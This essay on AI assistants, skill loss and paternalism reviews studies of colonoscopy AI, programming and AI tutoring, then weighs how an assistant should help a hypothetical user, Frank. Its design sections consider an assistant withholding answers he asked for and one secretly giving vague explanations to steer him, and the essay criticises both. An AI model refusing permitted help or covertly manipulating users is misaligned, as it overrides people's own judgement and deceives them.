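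In exams taken without AI, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, or by 0.26 with each class weighted equally. A gain of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could be much smaller, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59.

The trial can't show which tools worked. It also can't fully separate the tools' effect from that of the effort spent designing them, because an instructor who spends weeks thinking about where students get stuck may teach better even without the tools. But it does show that using AI while learning a skill doesn't always make people worse at it. The effect seems to depend on whether the learner still does the work that builds the skill.

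### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

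This is a large drop in something that matters to patients. But the study wasn't randomised, and according to the review, a change in the season or mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such drop in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. Afterwards their rate was 36.3 per cent, but this was not a significant improvement after adjusting for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The doctors who had found the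 most polyps from the start did most of the later procedures.

The estimates for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times what they had been. In Norway, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their earlier level, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12 that excludes the Polish figure. However, the two studies counted different growths. The Polish centres also used the software routinely, so their doctors may have begun to rely on it and paid less attention when it was off, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew they would have to do without it for at least a hundred procedures.

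*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with the software performed better later on, but the study included only six people.

None of this shows what will happen to Frank. A doctor who uses detection software still steers the camera and examines the bowel, so keeps practising most of the skill, whereas Frank's assistant does all of his reading. The closest evidence is the German survey in which adults who rarely used their literacy or numeracy skills began to lose them in their mid-thirties, but that survey did not study AI.

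### How common the problem is

The experiments lasted minutes or months, and most used tasks the researchers had chosen. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why broader evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' usage records cover far more people, but they show only what users produced with AI, not what they could do alone. The paper concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

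*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the practice records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill. There was no such association among users who had also competed in major international contests. Perhaps stronger programmers use AI to practise more, while weaker ones use it to avoid practising. But the researchers could only infer who was using AI, and they did not assign its use at random.

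It therefore seems likely that adults usually learn less from a task when an assistant does it for them than when they do it themselves. How much ability people lose over years of delegation remains unknown.

### When delegating is the better choice

Learning less is a loss only to someone who has a use for the skill, and most of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial may never need the Python library Trio again. Four of the 26 who worked without AI failed to finish the second task in time, while everyone with the assistant finished it. If they only wanted a working program, the assistant expanded what they could do in the time they had.

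Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose judging an AI tool by its effect on central capabilities, such as those on Nussbaum's list. They propose tracing that effect through conversion factors, which are the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what someone can do with a resource.

By this method, Frank's assistant is a new factor that helps him deal with his landlord, while his own reading is an old factor that may get weaker. Ratti and Graves say that policy shouldn't consider capabilities apart from the conditions that make them real. On that view, a designer should ask what Frank can do with his reading and his assistant together, which is probably more than before. Brune would object that a single measure can hide a serious lack of ability. If the company raises its price or closes Frank's account, he is left with only his reading.

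Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on facts about the person. Suppose a shopkeeper needs 24 hours of practice a year to keep up her bookkeeping. If her AI assistant breaks down once a year and she loses five hours as a result, she saves 19 hours by not practicing. But suppose the assistant also gets one in fifty of her 200 yearly entries wrong, and she loses ten hours to each mistake she misses. If she misses all four, she loses 40 hours a year, so the skill is worth keeping if it lets her catch them.

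The shopkeeper knows better than any designer how she wants to spend those 24 hours and whether she enjoys bookkeeping. The designer may know better than she does how often the assistant makes mistakes, which is a good reason to tell her the error rate but not to decide for her.

### Three ways to answer Frank

Suppose Frank gives his assistant a letter from the landlord and asks for a reply. A designer could build the assistant to respond in any of three ways:

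- It explains the letter and writes the reply.
- It does the same and offers to go through the letter with him so that he gets some practice.
- It refuses to explain the letter until he has tried to read it himself.

Suppose also that the designer's only reason for the offer or the refusal is Frank's own good. The responses then compare as follows under the two definitions of paternalism.

| Response | Does it restrict his liberty? | Does it override his judgement? |
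|---|---|---|
| Does the task | No | No |
| Does the task and offers to teach | No | No, unless it keeps offering after he has declined |
| Withholds the answer | Only if he has no good alternative | Yes, unless he asked for this |

The hardest question in the table is whether withholding the answer restricts Frank's liberty. A neighbour who won't read the letter for him doesn't interfere with him, and the same seems true of an assistant that he can easily replace. But if the landlord accepted replies only through an app with this assistant built in, the refusal would determine whether Frank could answer at all.

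On the judgement definition, whether he can go elsewhere matters little. He asked for a letter, and the designer decided he would be better off with a reading lesson. This is hard paternalism if he understands what he is giving up, even if the consequences are mild.

The same refusal isn't paternalistic if its purpose is to protect other people. To keep patients safe, a hospital could require its doctors to do some colonoscopies without AI, so that they can still find growths when the software fails. An employer could require programmers to debug by hand if they will later have to check code that an AI system wrote for a hospital or a power station. Frank's reading protects nobody else, so this reason doesn't apply to him.

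An assistant that simply does the task isn't paternalistic in either sense, but its designer can still be at fault if it does nothing more. The students in Bastani's study believed they were learning as much as everyone else. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with an assistant rated their own learning lower than programmers without one rated theirs, so adults may be better at noticing when they learn less. Still, someone who practises with an assistant to pass an exam is making a mistake if she lets it do all the work, and she might want to know.

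Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant, how this had affected their practice and what to watch for next. The note didn't tell them how much help to ask for, and full answers remained available. Participants who saw the notes had about half the odds of asking for a full answer as those who didn't, and they did better on the test. The statistical evidence is modest, since the improvement in scores would have just missed the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

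Other participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, and one point if they had asked for the full solution. This scoring had no significant effect on requests for full solutions or on test scores. It mainly led people to use the assistant less, perhaps even when its explanations would have helped.

On Cholbi's account, these two measures differ in the same way as the leaflet about exercise and the payment for going to the pool. The notes give people facts to weigh for themselves. The points give them a reason to practise that is unrelated to why they might want the skill. In this experiment, the less paternalistic measure also worked better. But Maier's participants knew that a test was coming. Frank has no test to prepare for, and a note after every letter would soon become pestering. It would respect him more to explain once what he may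 be losing and let him turn off further reminders.

### Asking for an assistant that holds back

Withholding answers is much easier to justify when the user has asked for it. Maier and colleagues list three commercial examples, ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. A woman who turns on such a mode to learn statistics is using the assistant to carry out her own plan, even if it sometimes annoys her. She should be able to turn it off, perhaps after confirming that she means it.

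Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, build a general theory on this kind of choice. They come from universities and from AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that work on AI has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim at systems that help people flourish. They recognise that such a system could become paternalistic if its designers hid their own values in it and steered users towards them. They therefore argue that flourishing should be "user-authored". Some people may want an assistant that just follows instructions, and others should be able to choose one that supports their long-term development. They call this "consented guidance", rather than "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals.

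The designer provides an assistant that can teach, and the user decides whether to learn from it. This is close to the standard approach of securing capabilities and letting people choose whether to use them. It also allows for people who want help resisting their own impulses, which a rule of always obeying the latest request would not.

The proposal is less clear about who counts as the author of a system's aims. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to be able to decide them. If Frank's town votes for an assistant that makes people practise, its residents have consented as a group, but Frank may have voted against it. He would then be in the same position as anyone outvoted on any other paternalistic measure.

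### How an assistant differs from a state

A company that sells an assistant has less power over Frank than his city does, because it can't fine him and he can cancel his subscription. Arguments against state paternalism often depend on people being unable to leave easily, so one might conclude that a company may be as paternalistic as it likes. A strict piano teacher, for example, does her pupils no wrong by refusing to play the difficult bars for them, because they chose her and can find another teacher.

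This comparison works only if users know what they are getting. A fine arrives in the post, and Frank can complain to his councillor about it. If an assistant deliberately gave him vague explanations to make him read the letter himself, he might just think the letter was complicated. He couldn't object to a policy he didn't know about, and he would have no reason to switch to a competitor. Secretly steering him like this is worse than openly refusing to help, even if it gets him to read more.

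The scale of AI assistants' influence also matters. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If a change in how assistants respond affected the habits of only one in a hundred users, it would affect more than ten million people, far more than any piano teacher could. And if the few leading companies all adopted the same policy, users who disliked it would gain little by switching between them.

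Companies can make the shaping less hidden by publishing what they train their systems to do. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec for this purpose, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) states that the constitution directly shapes how Claude behaves. The current page of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, but says that Claude's behaviour may not always match it and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A published policy lets users and critics see what a company intends, but they still need tests to find out what the assistant does.

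According to Laukkonen and colleagues, documents like these can encode virtues as well as prohibitions, although current ones emphasize safety constraints. If a company added the aim of making its users more skilled, publishing that aim would give people a chance to object. But publication would not amount to consent, since few people read such documents before using an assistant.

### What to do for people who never choose

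Even if an assistant has a study mode, its designer still has to choose what it does for people who never open the settings. Maier's experiment suggests that small differences in this default matter, since most people didn't ask for a full answer when the assistant started with guidance.

When an assistant does the task by default, people who would have liked to learn miss some practice until they speak up. Withholding the finished work by default would force people who only want the task done to argue with the assistant every time. For adults, doing the task seems the better default because it takes their request at face value. An early, visible offer to teach would reduce the harm to people who want to learn, and so would a plain statement that people usually learn less when the assistant does the work.

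A designer can also have the assistant ask about the user's purpose when it is unclear. If someone asks for help with ten similar statistics problems in a row, the assistant could ask whether she is studying for an exam or just needs the results. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the question works much like the single confirmation that Heitzig and Potham's system would request before carrying out an order.

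Sometimes someone other than the user has a legitimate say in how an assistant helps. An instructor may set an assistant to hold back answers for a course, as many did in Li's trial, because students who enrol accept that the instructor decides how to teach it. That authority covers only the course, so if one of those students asks an assistant the same evening to explain her tenancy agreement, it should do so.
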